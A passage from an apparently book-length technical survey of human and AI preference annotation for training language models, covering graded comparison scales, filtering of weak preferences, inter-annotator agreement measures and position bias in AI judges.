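| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors than converted ratings in six of the seven tasks, though the gap was often small. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. If they did, the two methods should have been about equally accurate.

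The difference in speed is less impressive than it looks. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reuses the data, and its response counts imply that workers who compared gave only half as many answers as workers who rated. For the city distances, that would be 8 comparisons and 16 ratings, or about 10.5 seconds per comparison and 9 seconds per rating.

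Fewer errors per judgement still don't guarantee better final estimates, because a number can carry more information than a choice. For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true values from their answers. The average squared error was lower with comparisons than with ratings for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), but slightly higher for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks, most clearly for distances, where the rank correlation with the truth was 0.547, against 0.085 for ratings.

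Their theory explains why neither method is always better. If *n* ratings are spread evenly over *d* items, each item gets *n*/*d* of them, and the average squared error per item is σ²*d*/*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one rating. With comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the error is also proportional to *d*/*n*. Which method is better therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is and how far apart the items are, not on how much data is collected.

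The theory gives only loose limits on when each method is better. Under the bounds in an earlier version, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), comparisons are certain to be better only if ratings are at least nine times as noisy, and ratings are certain to be better only if they have less than about a seventieth of the noise of comparisons. Almost any real task will fall between these limits. The paper's more useful advice is to try both methods on a few items with known answers and measure the noise.

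None of the seven experiments asked workers to grade the difference between two items, but Shah and colleagues analysed a mathematical model in which people put a number on the difference. They found that its error also shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Asking for a grade as well as a choice therefore helps only if the extra detail outweighs the noise people add when judging how much better one item is.

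## The eight-point scale and other graded scales in AI feedback

Several AI developers have asked annotators to rate how strongly they prefer one response over another, then trained on little more than which response they chose. Anthropic did this with the eight-point scale it used for its 2022 helpful and harmless assistant.

### Anthropic's conversations

Bai and colleagues recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The roughly 20 most active workers had produced about 80 per cent of the data, so the researchers read their conversations and kept those who wrote well and varied their topics. They guessed that good writers would also be good judges of answers, and did not select workers by how often their choices agreed with anyone else's. Further hires from Upwork, a site for freelancers, brought this regular group to around 30. A second group from Mechanical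 Turk worked less regularly and mainly tried to make the model misbehave.

A worker typed a request for help with any text-only task, such as fixing a bug in code or planning a lesson on fractions. Two responses appeared, A and B, from either the same model or two different ones. The worker chose one, and the conversation continued from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

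In the helpfulness version of the task, workers chose the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming version, they tried to provoke harmful responses, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful one. A strong preference for A meant that A was much better in the first version but much worse in the second. Pooling the two kinds of data requires reversing the scores for one of them, as Likert did for statements worded in the opposite direction.

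The workers' choices also steered the conversations, so helpfulness conversations tended to get better as they went on and red-teaming conversations got worse. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend that other developers have workers mostly choose the better response.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes this second task in more detail. At the end of each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0, "not successful", to 4, "very successful". The ratings clustered at 0 and 4 across 38,961 conversations, so the five options often worked almost like two. The researchers also tried asking how harmful the responses were and how easily someone could act on them, but saw no clear signal in the answers.

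Anthropic collected the comparisons in three stages, with better models each time.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that imitated a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several attempts by that model, usually 16, according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, which Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |
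| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

The later pairs were probably harder to grade, because both responses had already scored well with a reward model. Bai and colleagues noticed that choosing between responses got harder as conversations grew more sophisticated. A rule that drops weak preferences may therefore have removed a larger share of the later data.

A few of the comparisons in the last stage involved no grade. Upwork workers could edit one of the responses, and the researchers then stored a comparison between the edit and the original, assuming the edit was better. This affected less than 10 per cent of that stage's data.

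### What the buttons meant

Workers could show how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues don't state in their text how many options the interface had. Lambert gives the number as eight in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and adds that an even number of options rules out ties. Lambert's illustration marks the positions with "greater than" signs, but the workers seem to have seen only the letters A and B on buttons of different sizes, since their instructions mention "the small A or small B" near the middle. If so, the buttons had no wording such as "slightly better" or "much better", and each worker had to decide how large a difference deserved a large button.

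The instructions were more specific about the small buttons. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used an earlier version of the interface in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* and linked to the workers' instruction sheet, which the GitHub user jareddk posted with the heading *Train an AI Assistant to Be Helpful and Honest*. Workers were to click a smaller button if the responses seemed about the same or if they were unsure which to pick. Under longer instructions from the 2022 project, they were also to choose a button near the middle when the responses were equally helpful or unhelpful, and especially when both had serious problems, so that the model would not learn bad behaviour from either.

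So a click on a small button could mean that the responses were about equally good, that both were bad, or that the worker couldn't tell. In the earlier example of two answers that recommend different doses of a medicine, a worker with no medical knowledge should click a small button because they are unsure, even though one answer might be dangerous and the other safe.

On an eight-point scale, dropping the weakest preferences and treating the rest as equal binary choices has the following effect.

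| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Training record | A | A | A | None | None | B | B | B |

The two central positions, 4 and 5, together act as a tie, though Bai and colleagues don't describe them this way. The scale forces workers to lean one way, which is the usual argument for an even number of options. But the filter then discards the slightest preferences, so whether a worker clicks 4 or 5 makes no difference to the training data.

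The filter and the conversion to binary choices also remove much of the information in the grades. If workers used all eight positions equally often and made no errors, each judgement would carry 3 bits. Dropping positions 4 and 5 would discard a quarter of the judgements, and converting the rest to binary choices would leave 1 bit in each, for an average of 0.75 bits per original judgement.

Some of that loss is deliberate, since there is little reason to teach a model which of two bad answers a worker happened to click. But it also changes what the reward model's predictions mean. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model for helpfulness predicted workers' choices with very accurate probabilities. They tested it on comparisons from the same filtered dataset, so the probabilities describe how people choose when they have more than the weakest preference. The model would probably look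 overconfident if the test pairs included near-ties.

### OpenAI's nine-point scale of confidence

OpenAI had already tested whether it helps to drop weak judgements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and published a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries. Annotators first read the summaries without the post and wrote down their interpretations, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had already read the post. They then read the post and rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

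OpenAI's scale measures confidence rather than preference strength, so annotators should give an extreme mark to two summaries that differ only by a spelling mistake. Annotators could also express indifference, presumably by choosing the midpoint, which Anthropic's scale lacked.

Stiennon and colleagues allowed for annotators meaning different things by the same level of confidence. The researchers judged some of the same pairs themselves and set a separate cut-off for each annotator, so that judgements above it would agree with their own 80 per cent of the time on average. The invented figures below show how this works for two annotators who use each level equally often.

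| Distance from the midpoint | Agreement at this level, annotator X | Agreement at this level or above, X | Agreement at this level, annotator Y | Agreement at this level or above, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 77% | 54% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 74% | 82% | 62% | 72% |
| 3 | 82% | 86% | 72% | 77% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 82% | 82% |

Annotator X's judgements count as high-confidence if they are at least two steps from the middle of the scale, but Y's must be four steps away. Setting separate thresholds accounts for people using the same options differently, but makes more work for the researchers. It also treats the researchers' preferences as the standard, so an annotator with firm but different tastes would look unreliable.

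Stiennon and colleagues used the cut-offs to filter the validation data, the comparisons developers set aside to choose between versions of a model. They trained reward models with various settings and random starting points, and kept the one that best predicted the high-confidence judgements. Leaving out the less certain judgements makes it easier to tell which version is better.

Low-confidence judgements improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but training on them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

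OpenAI's result is a reason to doubt Anthropic's filter, but OpenAI's low-confidence group could include several levels of the scale, whereas Anthropic dropped only the weakest grade, which it had told raters to use for pairs of bad responses. The result still suggests that weak judgements should get some weight, but less than strong ones.

Stiennon and colleagues also had annotators rate single summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The accuracy scale left little use for a 6. A summary could score at most 5 if it included any statement that was not in the post, however small, and a 7 meant that it had no incorrect or misleading statements. The instructions referred anyone confused about the 6 to a list of frequently asked questions.

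### Other formats

Later projects changed the number of options, the wording and the treatment of ties. Meta collected graded comparisons for Llama 2, a family of language models it released in 2023. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describe two datasets published by the chipmaker NVIDIA. MultiPref, a research dataset from 2024, has several judgements of each pair. Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two models.

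| Project | Options | Midpoint | Wording | What the developers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | 9 | Yes | Confidence that one summary is better | The choice, with a confidence cut-off for validation data only |
| Anthropic's assistant | 8, according to Lambert | No | Larger and smaller A and B buttons | The choice, without the weakest grade |
| Llama 2 | 8, as a choice and then four levels | No | Significantly better, better, slightly better, negligibly better or unsure | The choice and the grade |
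| HelpSteer2-Preference | 6, plus "neither response is valid" | No | Much better, better, slightly better | A merged grade, without zeros in training |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 6, plus "neither response is valid" | No | Much better, better, slightly better | A merged grade, without zeros in training |
| MultiPref | 5 | Yes | Clearly or slightly better | Every annotator's judgement |
| Arena | A winner or a tie, without grades | Yes | Which response is better | The choice or tie |

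Like Anthropic's format, Llama 2's has eight positions, four on each side. But it labels each level in words, and the label "negligibly better or unsure" explicitly combines near-equality and doubt. Meta kept these weakest judgements and used the grades in training, so that a stronger preference required a larger difference in reward.

The preferred response in any comparison may still be bad. For safety comparisons, Meta therefore also had annotators record whether each response was safe, which distinguished a choice between two safe responses from a choice between two unsafe ones. Both responses were unsafe in 35 per cent of the pairs, both were safe in 47 per cent, and only the preferred one was safe in the remaining 18 per cent. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

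The HelpSteer annotators had a separate option for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless. Anthropic had used its small buttons for both these pairs and close ones. The separate option distinguishes the two, but annotators who find two good answers equal still have to favor one.

Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to discourage annotators from staying neutral and to make them look for small differences. They have some evidence that such differences exist. The same annotators had first rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and the merged comparison still favoured one response in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. This supports collecting comparisons as well as ratings, but it can't show that a tie option would have hidden those preferences.

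MultiPref offers a tie option. Kaufmann and colleagues removed long texts from the dataset, and about 26 per cent of the remaining judgements were ties, which they ignored in both training and testing. Researchers can therefore end up discarding explicit ties just as they can discard pairs given Anthropic's weakest grade. An explicit tie still shows more clearly what the annotator meant, because it doesn't include slight but real preferences.

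### How researchers merge several people's grades

Most HelpSteer2-Preference pairs have grades from three to five people. A negative grade means response 1 is better and a positive grade means response 2 is better, with sizes from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"). To get a single grade, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar grades and rounded to the nearest whole number. They dropped the pair if those three grades spanned more than 2 points or if the average rounded to 0. The first two rows below are their examples, and the others are invented.

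| Grades | Three most similar | Range | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1.33 | Dropped for disagreement |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | Dropped as 0 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 2 | 1.67 | Response 2 better (2) |
| −3, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1.67 | Response 2 better (2) |

In the last row, one annotator's strong preference for response 1 has no effect. The procedure treats that annotator as an outlier, which is sensible if they misread the question but not if they noticed an error that the others missed.

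Together, the two filters keep a pair only when the three most similar annotators all chose the same response. Since nobody could answer 0, three annotators who disagreed over the winner could have grades within a range of 2 only if each grade was −1 or 1, and the average would then round to 0. Any three who chose the same response pass both filters, because grades on one side of zero never differ by more than 2. The grades still affect which three annotators count and how strong the merged preference is.

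The forced choice doesn't prevent ties in the merged grades. The range filter removed about 10 per cent of the pairs and left 9,125. Of these, 22 per cent had a merged grade of 0, and dropping them left 7,118. These zeros differ from a tie reported by one person, because each annotator had leaned towards one side or the other and the group had split.

The averages also treat the grades as interval data. "Slightly better" for one response is two units from "slightly better" for the other, the same distance as between "slightly better" and "much better" for a single response. Two annotators who find the responses nearly equal but lean opposite ways may disagree less than that distance suggests. Grades of −1, 1 and 2 would fail the range filter, even if all three annotators saw only a modest difference.

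HelpSteer3-Preference has the same options and almost the same rules, but a single answer of "neither response is valid" removes the whole pair. In the earlier dataset, Wang and colleagues excluded only that annotator's answer. Both datasets code this answer as −100, so anyone averaging the raw grades has to remove it first. The newer dataset has 40,476 pairs and drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries or regions. NVIDIA published the pairs with a merged grade of 0 but did not use them to train its reward models.

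The pattern of grades varied even though the six options were the same. In the newer dataset, merged grades for general questions, science and coding clustered around −2 and 2, while grades for questions in languages other than English peaked at 0, as they had in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, the contractor that managed the annotators for the first three subjects, may have encouraged stronger judgements than Translated, which managed those for the multilingual questions. They also suggest that the multilingual questions were easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations.

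Neither explanation fits every case. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where the grades peaked at 0. The coding questions also came from ShareGPT, but their grades had two peaks. Scale AI may have changed its training between the projects, or coding answers may differ more in quality. Either way, a grade of 2 in one part of the dataset may not represent the same preference as a 2 in another.

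Researchers who use MultiPref have to merge four judgements for each pair, two from crowdworkers and two from experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses the grades to find serious disagreements by setting aside pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) keeps half-steps for slight preferences about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but reduces the overall preference to A, B or a tie.

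With two people in each group, a majority vote can't settle a disagreement, and the experts disagreed on about half the pairs. *Whose Gold?* (2026) tested five rules for resolving such splits and used the results to rank six language models. Under four of the rules, the experts' judgements and the crowdworkers' produced the same ranking. The fifth rule preferred A to a tie and a tie to B, and under it the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.467, where 1 means identical. The reverse rule caused no such drop. The paper attributes the difference to B winning 1.78 times as often as A in the data. Its main analysis avoids the problem by using only pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other.

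### Recent practice and what remains private

The projects from 2025 and 2026 that describe their methods still mostly use a few grades on each side. In *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis* (2025), professionals compared slide presentations separately for content, coherence and design. They could call either one significantly or slightly better, or call the two similar in quality. They also had to explain each preference in one to three sentences and could add up to three labels for the reasons, such as clearer transitions.

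HelpSteer3-Preference also required annotators to give a reason of 10 to 50 words. These reasons could make weak grades less ambiguous, because they may show whether an annotator saw a small difference or was unsure about a large one.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a five-point scale to study how chatbots should use what they remember about a user. Participants could call either response much or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. After removing incomplete pairs and careless work, the researchers had 821 judgements from 87 people. They tested models only on the "much better" judgements, because people who repeated a comparison changed sides more often when their first preference had been slight. This filter is stricter than Anthropic's because it drops one of only two grades on each side. It makes the test more dependable, but a model could pass and still do badly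 on close pairs.

AI models now also do some of the annotation. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human annotators work with external tools and advanced language models, and the labels they verify then guide annotation by other models. For HelpSteer3-Preference, by contrast, NVIDIA let annotators search the internet but forbade them to use language models.

Much less is public about the data behind the leading commercial models. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found that technical reports on such models stressed the quality of preference data but gave little or no detail about it. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders also don't know how the developers of the latest models divide the work between human and AI judges. They therefore can't tell whether an eight-point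 scale is still common, or whether developers still discard the weakest grade.

Contracts are part of the reason. Lambert reports that companies supplying preference data often include default terms that forbid buyers from publishing what they make with it. In its instruction sheet, which is now public, Anthropic told workers to keep all details of the project confidential.

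## How consistently people and AI judges use the grades

Two annotators can agree completely about a pair of answers and still mark different positions on the scale, because people use the response options differently. The same person may also give a different grade on another day. AI judges have both problems, some to a greater degree than people do.

### Habits that change the answer

Some people tend to agree with whatever a statement says, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. Krosnick and Presser (2010), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, report that across ten studies an average of 52 per cent of people agreed with a statement, but 42 per cent disagreed with its opposite. Without acquiescence the two figures should be about equal, so the ten-point gap is a rough measure of the habit.

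A researcher with many items can cancel much of the effect of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, by wording half of the items the other way. Suppose a person always marks one step closer to agreement than they mean. This adds 10 to their total over ten statements in favour of public transport and subtracts 10 over ten statements against it, which the researcher scores in reverse. The method can't be used with a single item. Acquiescence should matter little when people compare two AI responses, since there is no statement to agree with.

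Some people favour the ends of the scale, and others the middle. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) compared secondary school students in four places and found that those in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than those in Canada and the United States, while the Americans chose the extremes most often. The merged grades in HelpSteer3-Preference have a standard deviation of 2.04 for general questions and 1.70 for multilingual ones, but the contractors and questions differed too, so this isn't a clean comparison of countries.

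People may also favour an answer because of where it appears. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response 41.6 per cent of the time and the first 36.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may remember the later response better, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The same annotators' separate helpfulness ratings slightly support the second explanation, since the second response was rated higher 39.3 per cent of the time and the first 33.9 per cent. But the annotators may have read the responses in the same order for both tasks, so the ratings can't show which explanation is right.

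Two other experiments with people had conflicting results. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how annotators read, found no bias towards the first or second response. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found a strong bias towards the later response, whether people read the responses or listened to them. The second experiment presented the responses one after the other, and the results probably differ because people who can look back at both responses depend less on memory.

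### The same opinion, two grades

Suppose annotators X and Y have the same opinions of four pairs of answers and grade them on the eight-point scale, where low numbers favour A. X, however, leans towards whichever answer is labelled A.

| Pair | X's grade | Y's grade | X's grade minus X's average | Y's grade minus Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
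| 3 | 5 | 6 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | +2 | +2 |

Person X gives the first pair a 2, and person Y gives it a 3. X's average grade is 4 and Y's is 5. Subtracting each person's average from their grades, which statisticians call centring, makes their grades identical.

Centring doesn't correct for one person using more of the scale than another. If X's grades were 2, 2, 7 and 7 and Y's were 3, 3, 6 and 6, both averages would be 4.5, and the centred grades would still differ. Dividing the centred grades by each person's standard deviation, 2.5 for X and 1.5 for Y, would make them match.

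Both corrections can remove real differences. Suppose a third annotator happens to get four pairs in which A really is better, and grades them 1, 2, 2 and 3. The average is 2, so centring turns the 3 into +1, which looks like a preference for B. Dividing by the standard deviation would likewise hide the fact that one person's pairs differed more in quality than another's. Centring is therefore safest when people have judged the same pairs, or large random samples of them. If a computer also assigns the labels A and B at random, everyone's average should be close to 4.5, and a researcher can treat a persistent departure from it as a lean towards one label. (OpenAI's separate cut-offs for each annotator instead used the researchers' own judgements as the reference.)

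Adjusting where the scores fall can make a large difference with single ratings. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested AI models as reviewers of research papers, using human scores as the standard. Comparing papers worked better than rating them individually, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for where each method tended to place its scores.

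### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators grade the same 100 pairs with four options: A much better, A slightly better, B slightly better and B much better. Each uses the options 20, 30, 30 and 20 times, respectively.

| Steps between the two grades | Pairs | Pairs expected by chance | Penalty per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 26 | 0 |
| 1 | 44 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 9 |

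Exact agreement is 46 per cent. Agreement within one step is 90 per cent, but two people who graded at random with the same frequencies would reach 68 per cent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here that gives (0.46 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or 0.27. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

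Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, so researchers often use a weighted version for ordered grades. The usual penalty is the square of the number of steps between the two grades. The penalties for the observed pairs add up to 44 + 32 + 18 = 94, while the total expected by chance is 42 + 96 + 72 = 210. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 94/210, or 0.55.

The squared penalty assumes that all steps are equal, which is doubtful at the centre of a comparison scale. Suppose that in 16 of the 44 pairs with grades one step apart, one annotator chose "A slightly better" and the other "B slightly better". They picked different winners, yet the penalty is the same as for "A slightly better" and "A much better". They also picked different winners in the ten pairs with grades further apart, so they disagreed about the winner in 26 pairs and agreed in 74 per cent of all pairs. A researcher who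 plans to train on binary choices therefore needs this percentage as well as the weighted kappa.

### How often people agree

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers chose the same response in only about 63 per cent of roughly 320 comparisons. They called this agreement poor, but suspected that the sample was harder than the rest of the data. If each group chose A and B equally often, 63 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26. Two groups that each independently matched a correct answer about 75 per cent of the time would also agree this often, so the workers weren't necessarily close to guessing. But the sample came from the filtered dataset, which excluded the pairs that workers had given the weakest grade, so agreement on all pairs would probably be lower.

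Agreement varies with the task. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, reports nearly 80 per cent agreement between human annotators on 300 pairs of responses. In *DesignPref* (2025), designers compared pairs of app screens and agreed on the winner 62.4 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.25. On the full four-grade scale, they chose the same grade 38.6 per cent of the time, and kappa fell to 0.11.

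When two designers chose the same winner, they also gave the same strength about 62 per cent of the time (38.6 divided by 62.4). About a quarter of all judgements were strong, so two people assigning strength at random in that proportion would match about 63 per cent of the time. One designer's grade of strength was therefore almost no help in predicting another's. Averages were more informative, because types of screen with more strong judgements also had more agreement about the winner (a correlation of 0.77 across 20 types).

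Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw grades in HelpSteer2-Preference. It rose to 0.843 after they filtered out outliers and wide disagreements, and to 0.878 after they removed pairs with a merged grade of 0. HelpSteer3-Preference reached 0.890 after similar filtering. Wang and colleagues take the increase as a sign that removing outliers works, but the filters select for agreement, so the filtered figures would be high almost regardless of how people graded.

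Filtering can produce high agreement even from random grades. Suppose three annotators pick grades from −3 to 3, without 0, at random. The filters keep only pairs on which all three chose the same side, so a quarter of the pairs remain. Two annotators' grades on those pairs differ only in strength, by an average squared distance of 4/3. The distance expected by chance is 28/3, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. The HelpSteer annotators clearly did better than chance, since their raw figure was 0.489, and this raw figure is the right measure of how consistently people grade.

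Zhao and colleagues converted their experts' ratings of paintings into a winner or a tie for each pair that had also been compared directly. The direct comparisons still showed more agreement, with a kappa of 0.373 against 0.306 for the converted ratings. At least four of the five experts agreed on 65.6 per cent of the direct comparisons and 52.7 per cent of the converted ones.

People can also grade consistently while disagreeing with one another. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they later rated some pairs again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. But agreement between annotators, on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form.

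### Whether strong grades are more reproducible

If grades record preference strength, people who repeat a comparison should choose the same side more often when their first preference was strong than when it was slight. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same side again in 73.9 per cent of cases where they had first answered "much better" and 58.6 per cent where they had first answered "slightly better". These percentages imply 34 of 46 and 17 of 29 comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

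Larger datasets show a similar pattern. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators agreed more often on pairs with a clearer difference, and that Meta's reward models also predicted the preferred response more accurately on those pairs. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether some annotators' grades in HelpSteer3-Preference predict which response another annotator will choose. Its results support using the grades as evidence of which response is preferred, but don't establish that the steps between grades are equal or that a grade measures confidence.

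So a strong grade is probably better evidence than a weak one of which response other people would choose, though they might not call it "much better" too.

### Reading a grade from an AI model

Researchers can often get more information from the probabilities an AI judge assigns to the possible grades than from the single grade it writes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text before writing one. If the instructions ask for a number from 1 to 8, a researcher can look up the probabilities of those eight numbers, divide each by their sum, and use the results as weights to calculate an average grade.

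If the probabilities of grades 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 30, 40, 20 and 10 per cent, the most likely grade is 3. The average is 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 5, or 3.1. Another pair might also get a 3 but have an average of 3.4, and the written grades would not show the difference.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the average grade with the most likely grade for four AI judges, using pairs of responses for which people had already chosen a winner. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Much of the gain came from pairs in which the two responses, rated separately, had the same most likely grade. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, rated responses from 1 to 9 without first writing an explanation, using averages raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent.

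Asking an AI judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score often reduced accuracy, because the judge then concentrated its probabilities on fewer grades. The experiment used models that are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

The average also combines the strength of a preference with uncertainty about it. A judge that splits its probability equally between 4 and 5 has an average of 4.5, and so does one that splits it equally between 1 and 8. The first split indicates that the answers are nearly equal, and the second that one is much better but it's unclear which. The spread of the probabilities distinguishes the two cases.

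### The swap test

A judge should prefer the same answer whichever order the two are shown in. On the eight-point scale, swapping the answers should therefore change a grade of *g* to 9 − *g*, so a 3 should become a 6. This tests a judge's consistency without anyone having to know which answer is better.

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B twice on a scale from 1 to 8, where 1 means the answer shown first is much better and 8 means the answer shown second is much better.

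| Shown first | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 3.1 |
| B | 0% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 4.3 |

The second average should have been 9 − 3.1 = 5.9, but it was 4.3, so the judge leaned towards the first answer both times. To correct for this, a researcher converts the second average back to the original order (9 − 4.3 = 4.7) and averages it with 3.1. The result is 3.9, a slight preference for A.

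The calculation separates the judge's preference from its bias. Its score was 1.4 below the neutral 4.5 when A came first, and 0.2 below when B came first. Half the sum of these distances, 0.8, is the bias towards whichever answer comes first, and half the difference, 0.6, is the preference for A. If the judge had reported only a winner, it would have picked the first answer both times, and the researcher would not have learned which answer it preferred.

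The correction assumes that the bias is equally large in both orders. That can't be true near the ends of the scale, because a judge that already gives a 1 can't give a more extreme grade. Averaging the grades also treats them as equally spaced.

In *RLAIF* (2023), an early paper on replacing human feedback with AI feedback, Lee, Phatale and colleagues averaged an AI judge's preferences over both orders of the two answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi later showed that accuracy depends on when the results from the two orders are combined. They had Llama-3.1-8B choose the first answer, the second or a tie. Accuracy was 56.7 per cent when they picked the likeliest verdict in each order and then combined the two verdicts. It rose to 73.1 per cent when they combined the probabilities before picking a verdict, because a strong preference in one order could then outweigh a weak one in the other.

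Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, applied the swap test to graded comparisons by three AI judges, scored from −2 to +2. Each judge compared 500 responses with a reference response in both orders. DeepSeek and Qwen models favoured the second position by 0.33, and a Nemotron model favoured the first by 0.89. When shown two copies of the same response, DeepSeek and Qwen called a tie at least 95 per cent of the time, but Nemotron only 42 per cent. Averaging the two orders removed Nemotron's position bias, but its preferences still had little relation to the quality scores that GPT-4 had given the responses, with a correlation of 0.10.

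AI judges often fail the swap test when they only pick a winner. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges compare news summaries of nearly equal length. Swapping the order changed the verdict in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. In seven of eight settings, the judges favoured the summary next to the article, whether it came first or second. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the verdict stayed the same after the swap in 64.8 per cent of comparisons on average. The judges picked the first position both times in 15.0 per cent of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2 per cent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports failure rates from 25.3 to 76.2 per cent for three smaller models.

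Letting judges call a tie didn't reliably make them more consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added a tie option to the plain question, total disagreement between the orders rose in six of eight settings, partly because judges called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. When judges compared the summaries on separate criteria, having them write an analysis first and allowing ties lowered disagreement by 44 to 65 per cent. But the same summary then won in both orders in only 9 to 29 per cent of cases, and judges called a tie both times in more than half.

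AI judges sometimes change their verdicts when they repeat a comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts on a task differed from the majority verdict. The order of the answers varied at random, which may explain some of the changes.

A judge can pass the swap test and still be biased, because a long or flattering answer stays long or flattering when its position changes. The longer summary won 74 per cent of the time before Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths, and 57 per cent afterwards. *PRIMEAPE* found that judges favoured responses from related models in nine of twelve combinations, by 5 to 11 percentage points.

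### Which format suits an AI judge

More grades don't necessarily make AI comparisons more accurate. Wang, Zhang and Choi gave Llama-3.1-8B two, three or five options for comparing responses, showed it the responses in both orders, and combined the probabilities. It predicted the winner correctly 74.2 per cent of the time with two options, 73.2 per cent with three and 70.0 per cent with five. The test checked only which response was better, so it doesn't show whether "much better" was a useful measure of how much better.

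Extra options help more when AI judges rate responses separately. Gondara and colleagues had their three judges use several formats to score 15,406 responses, then picked the best response to each prompt. The number of levels in use is the number of equally popular grades that would produce as many ties as the judges' actual scores.

| Format | Levels in use | Prompts with a tie for first place | Picked a response that GPT-4 had rated highest |
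|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

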